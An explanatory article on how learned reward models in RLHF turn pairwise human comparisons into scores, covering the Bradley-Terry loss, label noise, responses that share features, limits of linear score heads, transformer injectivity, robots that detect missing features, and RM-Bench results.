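# What a Learned Reward Model Can Express: Input Features, Coverage and Label Noise

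## How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

A reward model is a function that gives each output of an AI system a single score. Developers fit it to human judgments about which of two outputs is better. They use one when a goal is hard to write as a formula. Nobody has an equation for a helpful answer, or for a considerate way to carry coffee past someone, but most people can compare two attempts and pick the better one. Using these judgments to train an AI system is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

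*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) introduced the method to deep learning. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and marked the clip they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to the language model GPT-3. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the technique as now one part of a longer training process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers.

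The system that produces the outputs is called the policy. During training, the policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The objective usually also penalizes the policy for moving far from its starting point, because the scores are less reliable on outputs unlike those that raters compared.

### One comparison, step by step

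Suppose a prompt x asks how long to boil an egg. Response A gives a time in 20 words. Response B discusses the size of the egg in 40 words and never gives a time. A rater reads both and picks A, so A is the "chosen" response and B is the "rejected" one.

The reward model scores a response y to a prompt x using a vector of numerical features, φ(x, y). This toy case has two features: whether the response gives a time (1 or 0), and its length in tens of words. Then φ(A) = (1, 2) and φ(B) = (0, 4). A score head g maps the vector to a single number, the reward r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)). The simplest head is a weighted sum. With weights 0.9 and −0.1, A gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and B gets −0.4, a difference of 1.1.

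Training compares this difference with the rater's pick through the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where log is the natural logarithm and σ, the logistic function, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here σ(1.1) is about 0.75 and the loss is about 0.29. Had the rater picked B, the difference would have been −1.1 and the loss 1.39. Two equal rewards give a loss of 0.69 whichever response wins.

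The training algorithm then changes the weights to lower the loss. The size of the change depends on the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected (0.25 here), and its direction is the difference between the two feature vectors, (1, −2). With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.925 and −0.15, and the gap between A and B grows from 1.1 to about 1.2. This one comparison raised the weight on giving a time and lowered the weight on length, though nobody asked the rater about either feature. If both responses had given a time, the comparison would not have changed the weight on giving a time.

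### The Bradley-Terry model

The logistic function is in the loss because of an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that an item wins a comparison (its win probability) is its share of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a reward, the rule becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

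In Lambert's derivation, the loss above follows directly because the reward function that makes the recorded picks most probable also has the lowest average −log σ.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds of a win, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of winning. Each reward difference therefore corresponds to a specific win probability. A 75% win probability means odds of 3 to 1, so the reward difference is log 3, or 1.10. A 90% win probability corresponds to a difference of 2.20, and a 99% one to 4.60. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other.

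The assumption implies win rates that people's actual choices can contradict. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the score differences add up to 2.20, so A must beat C 90% of the time.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of conditions under which the Bradley-Terry model would hold. Every response has a fixed true value. A rater comparing two responses adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the larger sum. The difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. (A Gaussian distribution instead gives Thurstone's model, which has a very similar curve.) Under these conditions, raters disagree only because their biases scatter their judgments around a common value, which is a strong assumption for topics such as politics. *From Approximation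 to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defends the model on the more modest grounds that it yields a simple loss and that using it doesn't require believing human values really are scalar or logistic.

The model also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one response is much better than the other. The 2017 experiments instead added an assumed 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

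### The constant that comparisons leave free

Only reward differences enter the loss. Take the egg responses, with rewards 0.7 and −0.4, and add 100 to both: the difference is still 1.1, and so is every prediction about that pair. The same holds prompt by prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt, and state the consequence as a lemma:

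$$\big(r(x,y_1) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + f(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

so equivalent reward functions predict identical preferences. With a weighted-sum head the effect is easy to locate. Any feature that depends on the prompt alone takes the same value for both responses and drops out of the difference, so comparisons carry no information about its weight.

A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better. Developers often shift the scores to a convenient zero. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the shift set the average score of human-written demonstrations to 0, which fixes one overall constant but not the separate constant for each prompt. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts, which would tie those constants together, but developers usually compare responses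 to the same prompt. The free constants do no harm when training a policy under the standard objective, because Rafailov and colleagues also show that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy. But a raw score does not measure absolute quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs outside the training data, by whether its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and by the downstream behaviour it produces.

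### Where the features come from

Ranking sites estimate a separate score for each language model, but Sun and colleagues show why this approach fails for individual responses. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset for reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, far fewer than the number (on the order of N log N) needed to estimate separate scores reliably. Separate scores would also provide no way to score a new response. Features solve both problems, because what the model learns about a feature in one comparison applies to every other response that has it. When the head is a weighted sum, the procedure is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

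In robotics, the features are often a short list of measurements that an engineer chose. In a simulated task from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. Four measurements matter to the simulated human: the distance to a laptop, the distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. The robot adds up each measurement along the path and takes a weighted sum of the totals. It can learn only those wishes that can be expressed as weights on the measurements in its list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) says the choice of features is critical to which reward functions can be learned, and notes that designers can also learn features from data or have a language model propose them.

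Lists of features made by hand do leave things out. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, began with four driving features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions) and let a small neural network learn a fifth from each driver's choices. Predictions on new pairs improved for 14 of 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the original four features already predicted best. The study is small, but this pattern is what one would expect if the four features had missed things most of the drivers cared about.

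The form of the score head can also limit what a reward model expresses. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, consulted aerospace engineers to define 30 features for scoring simulated jet flights. In one task, the ideal was to stay 20 units behind another aircraft. A weighted sum that includes the raw distance can favour shorter or longer distances, but it cannot favour 20. A neural network can, and so can a decision tree, which assigns scores using a series of threshold rules such as "distance below 25". Using simulated raters in place of pilots, Bewley and colleagues found that trees, which a person can read, were competitive with neural networks.

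A language model learns its features instead of using ones picked by hand. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector, the hidden state, at each one. The hidden state at the last token depends on the entire prompt and response, and this vector usually serves as φ(x, y). The head is a single linear layer that turns this vector into one number. To build the 2022 reward model, the developers started with a version of GPT-3 that they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations. They removed the final layer, which normally converts hidden states into predictions of the next token, and had the network output a single number instead.

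The rest of the network, the encoder, can stay frozen or train along with the head. Sun and colleagues keep it frozen in their theory, so the embedding (another word for the feature vector) is given and only the head is trained. Freezing the encoder fixes in advance which differences between responses reach the head. Training can amplify differences that the original vector barely represented, but the loss encourages this only where it helps predict the recorded choices. In both cases, φ is a fixed function after training, and the reward depends on a response only through φ.

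### The loss of a perfect predictor

Even the lowest achievable training loss for a reward model is usually well above zero, because raters can label the same pair differently and no single probability can match both labels. Suppose 75% of a pool of raters prefer A to B, and a predictor gives A exactly that probability. Its loss is 0.29 when a rater picks A and 1.39 when a rater picks B, for an average of 0.56. No other prediction has a lower average loss. Predicting 50% gives 0.69, and predicting 90% gives 0.65.

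Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, build their analysis on this floor. They write p̄ for the pooled win probability, the average over raters of the probability that each prefers the first response, and L* for the expected loss of a predictor that knows p̄ for every pair. The excess loss of a reward model is its own expected loss L(r) minus L*. With Δr for the reward difference, it equals

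$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\bar p \,\log\frac{\bar p}{\sigma(\Delta r)} + (1-\bar p)\,\log\frac{1-\bar p}{1-\sigma(\Delta r)}\right]$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses. It is zero exactly when the reward differences reproduce every win probability. In the example, predicting 50% has an excess loss of 0.13 and predicting 90% one of 0.09.

Raters disagree often enough for the floor on the loss to matter. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If the favoured response had the same win probability in every pair, that rate would imply a probability of about 84% and a floor of about 0.45, compared with 0.69 for guessing. If the probability varied between pairs, the floor would be lower, but no lower than 0.38. The study's reward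 models agreed with labellers from their training groups 72.4% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with each other, so an accuracy in the low seventies is weak evidence of a bad fit.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measures excess loss on 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes between 64 language models. It fits a Bradley-Terry model with one number per language model and no features. After a rough correction for sampling noise, the excess loss was about 0.0013 bits per comparison, where guessing would give a loss of 1 bit. But each of the 64 numbers is fitted to about 1,800 votes on many different prompts, and this averaging can hide a lot of disagreement about particular answers, so the result gives little reason to expect a similarly small excess loss from reward models that score single responses.

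### Three places where the process can fail

Excess loss measures how well a reward model fits recorded preferences on the kinds of pairs that raters saw, so a model with zero excess loss can still give scores that don't match what people want.

Responses to the same prompt that have identical features form a feature cell. The reward model gives every response in a cell the same reward, and neither a different head nor more comparisons can change that.

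The compared pairs limit what a reward model can learn, even when its features are rich. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected response is obviously bad. A model trained on such data may learn a preference about format, or about when to refuse, but nothing about subtle differences in truthfulness. Feature coverage is how well the feature differences in the compared pairs span the directions that matter.

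A reward model that predicts raters' choices as well as possible will reproduce any mistake they make consistently. If most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, no set of scores with one score per response can agree with all three majorities.

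## Outputs that share the same features

Responses in the same feature cell share a reward because the score head is a function, and a function gives one output for one input. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x, with φ(x, y₁) = φ(x, y₂),

$$r(x,y_1) = g(\phi(x,y_1)) = g(\phi(x,y_2)) = r(x,y_2)$$

When two responses have the same features, their reward difference is 0, so the Bradley-Terry prediction is σ(0), or 50%, whatever raters think of them. This holds for any function g of the features, including a weighted sum, a decision tree or a neural network of any size. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) observes that the features a designer picks also limit which rewards a robot can learn, however flexible the function applied to them.

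Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose binary features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A reward model that receives only the first feature must give the first and third responses the same reward. It therefore predicts that raters will prefer the first to the third half the time, but they do so a third of the time.

A comparison inside a feature cell also teaches the score head nothing. Write θ for the head's parameters and suppose the rater picked y₁. The gradient that training follows is

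$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss} = -\big(1-\sigma(0)\big)\Big(\nabla_\theta\, g(\phi(x,y_1)) - \nabla_\theta\, g(\phi(x,y_2))\Big) = 0$$

because the two terms in the large brackets are the same function at the same point. No change to the head can lower the comparison's loss of 0.69.

### A right dose and a wrong one

Sharing a feature cell also causes errors in comparisons with responses outside the cell. Suppose a prompt asks how much of a medicine to give a child. Response A1 gives the right dose. Response A2 is the same sentence with the wrong dose. Response B declines to answer and suggests calling a pharmacist. The features record whether a response gives a dose, its length and its politeness, so A1 and A2 share a feature cell and B lies outside it. Raters prefer A1 to B 90% of the time and A2 to B 20% of the time.

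A reward model that could tell all three apart would put A1 at log 9, or 2.20, above B, and A2 at 1.39 below it. The gap of 3.58 between A1 and A2 would correspond to a 97% win probability for the right dose. With shared features, A1 and A2 get a single reward, and the best value for it depends on how often each of them turned up in the comparisons with B. If A1 supplies a share s of those comparisons, the cell beats B with probability

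$$p = 0.9\,s + 0.2\,(1-s)$$

and the loss is lowest when the reward of the cell minus that of B equals log(p / (1 − p)).

| Share of comparisons from A1 | Win probability of the cell against B | Fitted reward of the cell minus that of B | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 76% | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 34% | −0.66 | 0.18 |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. Only the mix of responses changes, and it determines whether giving a dose comes out better than declining. The sign flips when A1's share falls below 3/7, or about 43%. The mix usually depends on which language model wrote the responses that raters compare, so a reward model could favour refusals if it was trained on an error-prone model's outputs and answers if it was trained on a more accurate model's outputs.

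The middle row's reward of 1.15 is too high for the wrong dose, even though the row looks like the good outcome. It implies that the wrong dose beats the refusal 76% of the time, but raters prefer the wrong dose only 20% of the time. A policy trained on this reward learns to give doses but doesn't learn to choose the right one.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. A million of them at a 50% share would pin down the value 0.20 very precisely, and the excess loss would stay at 0.28. Dong and colleagues write the general rule as a conditional average. The best that a reward model can aim for on a pair (y, y′) is

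$$\tilde p_\phi(x,y,y') = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\bar p(x,y_0,y_0') \,\big|\, \phi(x,y_0)=\phi(x,y),\ \phi(x,y_0')=\phi(x,y')\,\big]$$

which is the pooled win probability averaged over every pair of responses with the same features as y and y′, weighted by how often each pair comes up. The 55% in the table is one such average. The distance between p̄ and this average is one of the two parts into which they split the excess loss.

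### Missing from the input or dropped by the encoder

Whether better training could rescue the dose example depends on where the difference between A1 and A2 disappeared.

Suppose the right dose depends on a child's weight, which raters can look up in a patient record that the reward model never receives. The response "give 5 ml" is right for one child and wrong for another, but the reward model gets the same text both times. Whatever its parameters, an encoder computes the same features from the same text, so no training on that input can separate the two cases. The only remedy is to change the input, for example by adding the record to the prompt.

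Now suppose the prompt states the weight, and A1 and A2 differ in that one has 5 ml and the other 50 ml. The text contains the difference. If the features coincide, the encoder discarded it, and training the encoder may bring it back. A toy encoder shows how. Let z be 1 for the 5 ml response and 0 for the 50 ml response, let the only feature be φ = ωz, and let the head multiply it by v. With ω = 0, both responses have feature 0 and share a cell. For a rater who picks 5 ml, the loss is −log σ(vω), and its derivatives are

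$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial v} = -\tfrac12\,\omega = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \omega} = -\tfrac12\,v$$

So even though the comparison doesn't help train the head, it can still change the encoder, as long as v isn't also zero. That change moves the two responses' features apart. Freezing the encoder prevents this.

This is not guaranteed, though. The training data has to include comparisons where the preference depends on the number, and distinguishing 5 ml from 50 ml is the easy part. A useful feature would have to combine the number with the medicine and the child's weight, and an encoder that never learned any pharmacology is unlikely to learn to do that from a few thousand preference labels.

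*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a paper on why language models give wrong answers that their own hidden states could have corrected, offers a way to express the difference in bits. For a true value V, a hidden state H and an output Y, it compares the information about V that is available in the state with the information that the output uses:

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}, \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1$$

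The ratio cannot exceed 1 because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that no computation on a signal can add information about its source. In a reward model, this means the reward contains no more information about whether a dose is right than the features do, and the features contain no more than the text does. If right and wrong doses are equally common, whether a dose is right is one bit of information. If the patient record is missing, the text may contain none of that bit. If the encoder drops the number, the text contains the full bit but the features contain none of it. A ratio near zero indicates a different failure, in which the features contain the bit but the head does not use it.

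The same distinction applies to robots with hand-made features. Katz and colleagues trained a network to learn an extra driving feature from only the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. The simulator recorded all of these from the start, so the four original features had left out available information. If nothing in the recorded state varies with carsickness, no learned feature could have let their reward model account for a passenger getting carsick.

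### Nearly identical features

Exact ties are unlikely between vectors of several thousand decimal numbers, but near-ties cause much of the same trouble. For a linear head with weights w, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$|r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)| = |w\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_2)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\phi_1-\phi_2\|$$

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two feature vectors and the double bars denote length. To put the right dose 3.58 above the wrong one, the head needs a weight norm of at least 3.58 if their features lie at distance 1, and at least 358 if they lie at distance 0.01.

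Weights that large also amplify irrelevant changes in the features. If rounding or an irrelevant change of wording moves the features by 0.01, a head with norm 358 can change the reward by 3.58, as much as the reward difference between the right dose and the wrong one. Scaling up the weights multiplies the useful difference and the error by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

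Training also takes much longer to find such weights. One gradient step changes the score gap between two responses by the step size times the probability the model gave to the losing response times the squared distance between their features. Starting from a 50% prediction with a step size of 0.1, the change is 0.05 at distance 1 and 0.000005 at distance 0.01, so a distance 100 times smaller makes learning 10,000 times slower. Developers also commonly penalize large weights. In practice, two responses with nearly identical features will often be scored as if their features were identical, with predictions close to 50% and a shared score that depends on the data mix.

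Long responses are one plausible source of near-ties. If a hidden state were the average of its tokens' vectors, changing one number in a 20-token response would move the state by a twentieth of the difference between the two number vectors, and in a 500-token response by a five-hundredth. Language models weight tokens very unequally, so they can preserve such a change far better than an average would, but its effect can still shrink with length. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, studied decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most language models. They proved that repeating a sequence's last token once more changes the final state by an arbitrarily small amount as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. In Google's Gemma 7B, two strings of ones that differed in length by a single digit had final states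 about as close as the number format could register at a length of around 50. Strings of random digits converged at greater lengths. When the task was to copy a string of ones, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

Few real responses consist of 50 ones, and trained models have some protection. Language models attend to the first token far more than its content would justify. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this limits how much the representations of the other tokens mix, which keeps them distinct.

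### Do language models ever merge two inputs?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that exact collisions essentially never happen. A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a finite context length and real-analytic (very smooth) components. It assumes that the parameters start from random values drawn from a continuous distribution and then go through any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes below 1. Under these conditions, all distinct inputs have distinct final hidden states with probability one.

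The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two fixed inputs as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, such as a curve in a plane. It is not zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the two inputs, for example by having an attention head copy the first token at which they differ. Random starting parameters therefore avoid the zero set with probability one. A gradient step can stretch or bend the space of parameters but cannot compress a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so training doesn't land there either. A designer can still cause collisions by giving two words in the vocabulary the same initial vector, so that swapping one for the other leaves the final state unchanged.

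Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They ran 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources through several models, compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart. They then took the 10 texts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model.

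This probably carries over to reward models, since the argument looks general enough. If it does, distinct outputs should very rarely share exactly the same features when φ is a language model's last hidden state. That would not be enough to show that the features are adequate.

The theorem guarantees only that the distance is above zero, and the tests don't target the pairs that matter most here. Two random texts differ in almost everything. In the second test, most pairs ended in different tokens, and the last token has the most direct effect on the last state. A pair that matters might differ only in a dose 300 tokens before the end. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) measured how far states move per token of difference between two inputs, and found that in the worst cases this shrinks as the context gets longer. It also found that raw distances grow with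 depth largely because the vectors get longer, so a figure like 0.62 means little without the scale of the features.

Limited precision can also make nearly identical hidden states exactly identical. In von Strauss's tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, rounding the hidden states to 8 bits produced no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues report no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the models' parameters, not the hidden states.

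A bigger problem is that features can keep information without keeping it in a usable form. A cryptographic hash almost never gives two texts the same string of digits, but nobody could train a linear head on hashes to recognize right doses. If features were merely distinct, a sufficiently flexible head could store a separate reward for every response, but those rewards wouldn't help it score new ones. A linear head needs right and wrong doses to differ in roughly the same direction across many prompts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* makes a related distinction.

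The 2026 paper distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that a model builds its hidden state as a weighted sum of feature directions, while linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries recovers the feature. The paper notes that a model can have linear representation without linear accessibility.

The recovery experiments don't close this gap either. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error. The algorithm used the states at every position, whereas a reward head normally receives only the last one. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) treats as an open question how the recoverable information relates to the directions a model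 uses for its predictions.

### Rankings a linear head cannot produce

Even when features differ clearly, a linear head cannot produce every ranking of the responses. Suppose the features of C lie exactly halfway between those of A and B. Then

$$r(C) = w\cdot\frac{\phi(A)+\phi(B)}{2} = \frac{r(A)+r(B)}{2}$$

and an average cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages. C can never outrank both A and B, and it can never rank below both. If length is the only feature, a rater who likes 40 words better than 20 or 60 has a preference that no weight on length can express. The aircraft task, in which a weighted sum could not favour a distance of 20, is the same problem. Suppose raters pick the middle length over either extreme 75% of the time, have no preference between the extremes, and compare each pair equally often. A positive weight helps on one side exactly where it hurts on the other, so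 the best weight is 0, and the model predicts 50% throughout.

Adding the square of the length as a second feature lets the head give the middle response the highest reward. With length in tens of words, the three responses become (2, 4), (4, 16) and (6, 36), and weights of 8 and −1 give rewards of 12, 16 and 12. This works because the middle response no longer lies on the line between the other two. If it were only a small distance ε from their midpoint, its reward could exceed their average by at most ‖w‖ε, so the head would again need large weights to reward it clearly more.

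A preference for exactly one of two properties fails in a similar way. Take a borderline request for which raters accept either a refusal or a set of instructions. They dislike a response that refuses and then gives the instructions anyway, and they dislike one that does neither. With one feature for refusing and one for instructing, the good responses are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the bad ones are (1, 1) and (0, 0). For any weights,

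$$r(1,0) + r(0,1) = r(1,1) + r(0,0)$$

so both good responses cannot outrank both bad ones. If raters pick the good response 90% of the time, and all four pairings of a good with a bad response are equally common, the best linear fit is again 50% everywhere, with an excess loss of 0.37. A third feature that is 1 only when both properties are present removes the problem: weights of 1, 1 and −2 give the good responses a reward of 1 and the bad ones 0.

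Thomas Cover worked out in 1967 how many orderings a weighted sum can produce in general. With two features, the count is easy to see. Picture the responses as points on a sheet of paper and the weights as an arrow, so that the ranking is the order of the points along the arrow. As the arrow turns through a full circle, two responses swap places only when the arrow is at right angles to the line joining them, which happens twice per turn. Four responses make six pairs and therefore 12 swaps, which divide the circle into 12 sections with one ranking each. There are 24 ways to order four responses, so half of them are out of reach. (The count assumes general position, which here means that no two of the connecting lines are parallel.) For n responses, two features allow n(n − 1) rankings, which is 20 out of 120 for five responses and 90 out of more than 3.6 million for ten. With more features,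 writing Q(n, d) for the number of rankings of n responses with d features, Cover's count follows the rule

$$Q(n+1,d) = Q(n,d) + n\,Q(n,d-1)$$

A third feature makes all 24 orderings of four responses possible, and in general n responses need n − 1 features.

This hardly restricts a language model on a single prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, enough for a linear head to put up to 4,097 responses in any order. But the head has to use the same weights for every prompt. A 1965 result of Cover's implies that a linear head with d features can match any set of picks on d comparisons in general position, half of the possible sets on 2d comparisons, and almost none when there are many more than 2d. Some of this restriction is useful, because if a head could match any picks at all, we would have no reason to expect it to predict new ones well.

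These limits apply to the features that reach the head. The layers below it are nonlinear, so an encoder trained along with the head can learn to compute a squared length or a "both properties" feature. With a frozen encoder, or a robot's fixed list of measurements, the head can use only the features it is given.

### Robots that detect a missing feature

A reward model fitted in the usual way always returns some weights, even when no weights fit well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tried to make a robot notice when this happens. Their robot learned from demonstrations and physical pushes instead of comparisons, but its model of people is closely related to Bradley-Terry. The probability that a person chooses a movement ξ is proportional to

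$$e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)}$$

where Φ holds the movement's features and θ their weights in a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The number β describes how closely the person's choices follow that cost. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at very high values the person always picks the cheapest movement. With only two options, the formula reduces to the logistic function of β times the cost difference.

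Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it together with θ. They kept the length of θ at 1, because doubling θ and halving β would give the same predictions. If some θ explains the person's behaviour, the estimate of β for that θ is high. If the person cares about something outside the robot's features, the behaviour looks random under every θ, so every estimate of β is low.

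In the demonstration study, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the instruction was to keep away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the correct weights. When the instruction was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, a distance none of the features measured, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all weights, at the lowest values of β, as one would hope.

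Two further tests went less well. With a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. This is a serious weakness, because missing features often correlate with known ones. The method can also wrongly signal that a feature is missing. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance along the whole path, so the ideal movement was to lower the cup to table height at once and then slide it across, but people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained even though the robot had the right feature, and the robot needed all 12 together to identify the correct weights.

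For pushes, the robot estimated β from wasted effort. Someone who wants the cup lower should push straight down. If a push lowers the cup a little but goes mostly sideways, the person was probably after something else. With u for the push, u* for the weakest push that would have changed the robot's features in the same way, k for the number of dimensions of the push and λ for a constant that weights effort, the estimate is

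$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

The robot used this estimate to work out the probability that its features could explain the push, and scaled its weight update accordingly. In a user study, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot lacked the relevant feature. In those tasks, the cautious robot's movements were significantly closer to the desired ones than those of a robot that learned from every push at full strength. In the other tasks, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported fewer unwanted side effects with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This fits the method, which stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't supply the missing feature. In a 2022 paper by Bobu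 and colleagues, a robot that detects a gap asks the person to teach it the feature.

Much of this may not transfer to a language model's reward head. With three features, there are few ways to explain a demonstration away, but with thousands, some set of weights will explain almost any single comparison. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that detecting missing features in richer spaces would take much more, and more varied, data. They also point out that a low β can result from either missing features or a wrong model of how people choose. The drug-dose example has the same ambiguity. At an even mix of right and wrong doses, the cell beats the refusal 55% of the time, which could equally come from raters who hardly care whether a response gives a dose or declines.

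## Measuring and widening what a reward model can tell apart

Researchers test real reward models on pairs much like the two answers in the medicine example, which differ in a single number. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong. The third keeps the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. If these scores are treated as Bradley-Terry rewards, the right answer would beat its one-word variant barely more than half the time, and the longer wrong answer would beat the right one 54% of the time.

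### Errors planted in good answers

Earlier benchmarks often took the good response from a strong language model and the bad one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write nearly all the responses, both right and wrong. For chat questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, the team sampled several answers and used reference solutions and unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the expected output) to select one right answer and one wrong one. Each safety pair contains a refusal and a compliant answer. The refusal is right for a harmful request and wrong for an innocent one, such as asking how to kill an enemy in a video game.

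Each response comes in a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed Markdown version. Pairing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three comparisons, the right response is more elaborate in another three, and the wrong response is more elaborate in the rest.

| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
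|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average, 70.1%, of the nearly 40 models tested in 2024. Its three accuracies correspond to log-odds of 2.09, 1.08 and −0.14. So a more elaborate style shifted the log-odds by 1.0 to 1.2, roughly as much as correctness did.

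A low score here can come from features that don't separate right answers from wrong ones, or from the weight the model puts on style. A reward model with only the first fault would score about 50% when styles match. Skywork scores 74.7%, well above that, so its features capture much of the difference, and its drop to 46.6% comes from the weight it puts on style. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does best when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

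In code and mathematics, missing or unused features look like the larger problem. Averaged over all nine comparisons, the Skywork model reached 95.7% on safety but only 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Scoring correctness separately from verbosity, as Nemotron does, should keep style out of the judgment, but it helps little if the model can barely distinguish working programs from broken ones. Nemotron's correctness scores separated right from wrong responses on safety, but the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

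Scores on RM-Bench have since risen. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.1% for a model that writes an analysis before its verdict. The model scores 92.4% on safety, 75.9% on mathematics and 73.1% on chat, but still only 63.2% on code. The paper calls its results state of the art, but its comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, so the best current score may be higher.

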